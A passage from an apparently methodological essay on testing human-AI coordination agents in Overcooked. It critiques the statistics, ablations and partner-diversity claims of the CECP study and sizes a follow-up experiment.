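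| The new agent responds better to a partner's plan | Share of offers used, or another response chosen in advance, in a kitchen where responding raises the score |

The score is the best measure for most diversity claims because the methods train their final agents to raise it. If pilot games show that scores can barely differ in the chosen kitchen, preference is a better measure, but the claim then has to be about preference.

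If preference is the main measure and each person chooses once between two agents, about 29 people are enough to detect, with 80 percent power, a preference that 75 percent of people share. If only 65 percent share it, the study needs about 85 people.

Before recruiting anyone, the researcher should write down the main measure, the kitchens and games it covers, the smallest difference that would matter, and the exact wording of any question. The other measures can help explain the main result, but they can't replace it if it is disappointing.

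When the measures disagree, the paper should report all of them for each kitchen, with confidence intervals, and mention the disagreement in its abstract. Researchers can also use the pattern of disagreement to decide what to check next.

| Result for the new agent | Possible explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, but people like it less | It does most of the work or gets in people's way | Each player's share of the jobs; collisions |
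| Similar score, but people like it more | It is easier to predict, or the study was too small to detect a score difference | Confidence interval for the score; comments about specific moments |
| Higher score, but fewer useful passes | Working separately pays in this kitchen | Scripted pairs that pass and that work separately |
| More useful passes, but a similar score | Passing has no advantage here, or the players pass slowly | The same scripted pairs; time between offer and pick-up |

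Suppose the score is the main measure and the new agent's teams make 0.2 more soups per game, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.8. If 70 percent of people prefer the new agent, the paper can report that preference but should still conclude that the study did not show a higher score. A new study with preference as its main measure could then test whether the preference replicates.

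## Applying the checks to a 2026 study

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, by Zhang, Liang, Fairhall and Jaques, is a good paper to try the checks on because its human study is more careful than most. It claims that an agent trained with varied partners in varied kitchens works better with new people than an agent trained with only varied partners or only varied kitchens.

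### The method and its closest baseline

The method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), builds on Jha and colleagues' cross-environment cooperation (CEC), in which an agent plays with copies of itself in a kitchen that changes from game to game. Zhang and colleagues train eight agents this way and save an early, a middle and a late version of each. They use the 18 saved versions of six agents as a partner population and keep the other two agents for testing. A new agent then trains with this population for 3 billion steps in randomly generated kitchens.

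The new agent also has a second task, which is to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen so far and its own next action. The next state depends partly on the partner's move, so good predictions require some anticipation of the partner. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\,p}\big[S(\pi, p; m)\big] - \lambda L$$

where $S$ is the team's score when agent $\pi$ plays with partner $p$ in kitchen $m$, $L$ is the prediction error and $\lambda$ is its weight. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the prediction task, and replacing $p$ with a copy of the agent removes the population. CEC is what remains after both changes.

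### What the simulations add

The paper starts with a foraging game on a grid with two goal squares. The two players earn a reward only while both stand on the same goal, so they have to settle on one. Zhang and colleagues ran the two-by-two test on each method, using familiar and new partners and familiar and new goal positions.

Every method did well when both the goals and the partner were familiar. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved, even with a familiar partner, so their results with new partners in that condition mean little. CEC coped with new goals but did worse when the partner was also new, earning about half as much as CECP. Both CEC and CECP could do the task with the goals in new positions, so the gap reflects how well they work with new partners. This is the paper's clearest result, though it comes from a game much simpler than Overcooked.

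In Overcooked, the single-kitchen methods were Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, self-play and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. They trained agents separately in each of the five original kitchens. CEC and CECP did not train in those kitchens, but CECP still had the highest average cross-play score in them. In 100 generated kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed, as they would with any partner, and CECP again beat CEC.

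The cross-play scores may make CECP look better than it is. The appendix describes a single pool of partner agents, and if all the CECP agents trained with it, they had adapted to the same partners before they were paired with one another. Separately trained CEC agents had no such shared experience. Training each CECP agent with its own newly drawn partner population would remove this doubt.

CECP also ranked first when paired with a human proxy in the original kitchens. That test adds little evidence, because the proxy was trained on only five recordings per kitchen, and only three in Forced Coordination.

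### How the human study was run

The researchers recruited 73 people through Prolific, aged 19 to 72. After a tutorial round, they randomly assigned each person to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person then played one 200-step game with each of six agents: CECP, CEC, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE. The median session took 34 minutes. Teams with CECP scored significantly higher than teams with each of the other five agents. People also rated CECP as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in their way than the others.

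The study passes many of these checks. Gessler and colleagues found large self-play gaps in both kitchens, so there is room for one method to beat another. The order of the agents was random. For each game, the software drew one of eight agents trained with different seeds, so one lucky training run could not decide the result. For comparison, the human study by Kang and colleagues had 40 participants and five seeds per method.

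How far the teams scored above what one player could score alone is harder to judge. Halving the rough solo scores for 400 steps gives about 25 points in Coordination Ring and 30 in Counter Circuit, or one to one and a half soups. Sarkar and colleagues marked the average solo score on their chart of the Coordination Ring results, so readers can see whether a team outscored a solo player. The CECP study had no scored solo game. The CECP paper also gives the human scores, error bars and ratings only in charts, so researchers planning another study can't get an exact lead in soups from it.

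The study reports ratings but no behavioural count, such as collisions, to compare them with. Jha and colleagues counted collisions with people in the same two kitchens, and Kang and colleagues reported collisions per delivery. Either measure for CECP would show whether the agent got in people's way less or whether people rated it more leniently because they had scored well.

### How far the statistics can be trusted

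One 200-step game per agent is very little play. In the CooT study, which used games of this length in Coordination Ring, teams averaged two to three soups, so one late delivery could change a score by a third or more. Averaging over 73 people reduces this noise, but only about 36 of them played in each kitchen. One game per agent also measures only first contact, which suits a claim about new people.

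The researchers compared scores with Welch's $t$-test, which treats the two sets of scores as coming from different people, but here the same people produced both. If good players score well with every agent, the test overstates the uncertainty and makes a real difference harder to find. In that case, the choice of test is no reason to doubt a significant result.

But the test also ignores the eight training runs, and this error goes the other way. With all 73 people pooled, about nine people met each run. If differences between people account for a share $r$ of the variation in scores and differences between runs for a share $s$, the true variance of the gap between two methods, divided by the variance that Welch's test assumes, is roughly

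$$1 - r + 8.1\,s$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.3. If the runs are all equally good, the test's standard error is about 20 percent too large. If runs account for 5 percent of the variation, the two errors nearly cancel. If they account for 10 percent, the true standard error is 23 percent larger than the test assumes, and a result with a p-value just under 0.05 would no longer be significant. The researchers could settle this by fitting a mixed model with terms for person and run to the data they already have.

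The paper also makes many comparisons and mentions no correction for them. Comparing CECP with five baselines takes five tests of the score, or ten if each kitchen is tested separately, and the seven survey questions add another 35. In the charts, two stars mean $p < 0.01$, which is the Bonferroni threshold for five tests, so a score difference with only one star may not remain significant after correction. For the 35 tests of survey ratings, the threshold is about 0.0014, so three stars ($p < 0.001$) are enough, but two may not be.

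None of this gives much reason to doubt that CECP was the best of the six with these people. We can be less sure that it is the best available, because the study left out E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the experiment by Jha and colleagues.

### What the lead over CEC can be credited to

CECP differs from CEC in its partner population and in its prediction task, and people played with only two of the four possible combinations.

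| Training partner | No prediction task | With prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | CEC: simulation and people | Not tested |
| Partner population | Simulation only | CECP: simulation and people |

The lower-left agent is the paper's ablation, CECP without the prediction task. Removing the task clearly lowered cross-play scores during training. The chart of this result shows only the two versions of CECP, so it does not show how much the population adds to CEC without the prediction task. No one played with the lower-left agent, and the paper does not include the upper-right agent, which would show what the prediction task does without a population.

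The gap matters more because an earlier attempt to add partner variety to CEC failed. Jha and colleagues made the training partner act at random half the time, as in E3T, and the cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. Zhang and colleagues cite this attempt as their reason for looking for a further technique. The failure may mean that varied partners help in changing kitchens only when the agent has something like the prediction task. But random moves are a crude kind of variety, and a population of competent partners might have worked without such a task.

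The paper's measurements also count against a simple explanation based on partner variety. The appendix gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence for each partner population and between its two most similar partners.

| Partner population | Coordination Ring, all partners | Coordination Ring, two most alike | Counter Circuit, all partners | Counter Circuit, two most alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 0.456 | 0.169 | 0.493 | 0.179 |
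| MEP | 0.409 | 0.124 | 0.366 | 0.136 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.384 | 0.152 | 0.377 | 0.137 |
| CECP | 0.245 | 0.089 | 0.334 | 0.131 |

In both kitchens that people played, CECP's population was the least varied of the four on both measures. The paper's summary that CECP is about as diverse as Fictitious Co-Play is true only of the average over five kitchens. The comparison is imperfect because each population was measured in situations from its own games. Still, if variety of action mattered most, CoMeDi should have had the advantage.

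The few differences in CECP's population could be the useful ones. In Coordination Ring, some partners holding an onion in the bottom left corner go up and start a clockwise trip, and others go right and start an anticlockwise one. The population therefore contains both directions, but the convention audit is only half done because the researchers did not label the routes people took or check whether the CECP agent followed them.

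The researchers have better evidence that the agent adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation, the top pot holds two onions and the right pot holds one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to drop its onion in the right pot, which is nearer, and leave the partner to fill the top one. With a weak partner, it goes to the top pot and gets at least one soup cooking. This suggests that the benefit comes from the early and middle copies in the population rather than from a variety of conventions. The researchers say that the agent's internal state captures "broad skill level" rather than what a particular partner intends.

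It is also unclear whether this ability needs the prediction task. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* describes Overcooked agents with memory that formed internal representations of what their partners could do after training with varied partners and no extra objective. The CEC agent showed no sign of tracking its partner's skill, but it lacked both the population and the prediction task, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

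CECP also used more compute than CEC. If each partner trained for 3 billion steps, as the final agent did, one CECP agent required 21 billion steps in total, seven times as many as a CEC agent. Jha and colleagues report that CEC was still improving when they stopped at 3 billion steps, so training it for longer might reduce CECP's lead.

### The smallest follow-up

Two arms would be enough to test whether the partner population helps people. One is CECP, with a new partner population for each training run. The other is the missing upper-right agent, which has the same network, prediction task and kitchens but trains with a copy of itself. It should train for the same 21 billion steps, or stop earlier if its score levels off.

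Each person would play four 400-step games with each agent, two in Coordination Ring and two in Counter Circuit. Half of the people would play with CECP first. At five steps per second, all the games would take each person about 11 minutes. The main measure would be the average score, and the study would report scores from the first game in each kitchen separately.

For the sample size, take one soup per game as the smallest difference that matters. Assume that people's average scores have a standard deviation of 40 points and a correlation of 0.5 between agents, and that training runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. With $K$ runs per arm and $n$ people, 80 percent power requires

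$$\frac{2 \times 10^2}{K} + \frac{2 \times 40^2 \times (1 - 0.5)}{n} \le \left(\frac{20}{2.80}\right)^2 \approx 51$$

The study needs 52 people with ten training runs per arm and about 145 with five, so training more agents is cheaper here than recruiting more participants. I would round up to 60 people, which gives each run six and leaves a small margin for the error in estimating variation from only ten runs. Training is still the larger expense, at roughly 70 processor-days per arm, based on about a day per 3 billion steps on one graphics processor.

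If CECP wins, the result would reflect its whole partner population, including the weaker copies, so it wouldn't show whether varied skill or varied conventions made the difference. A third arm could separate the two by using 18 copies saved at different stages of a single training run. These partners would cover the same range of skill but share one learned way of playing. Comparing CECP with both controls, with a correction for two tests, would raise the minimum sample from 52 people to about 73, the number the original study recruited.
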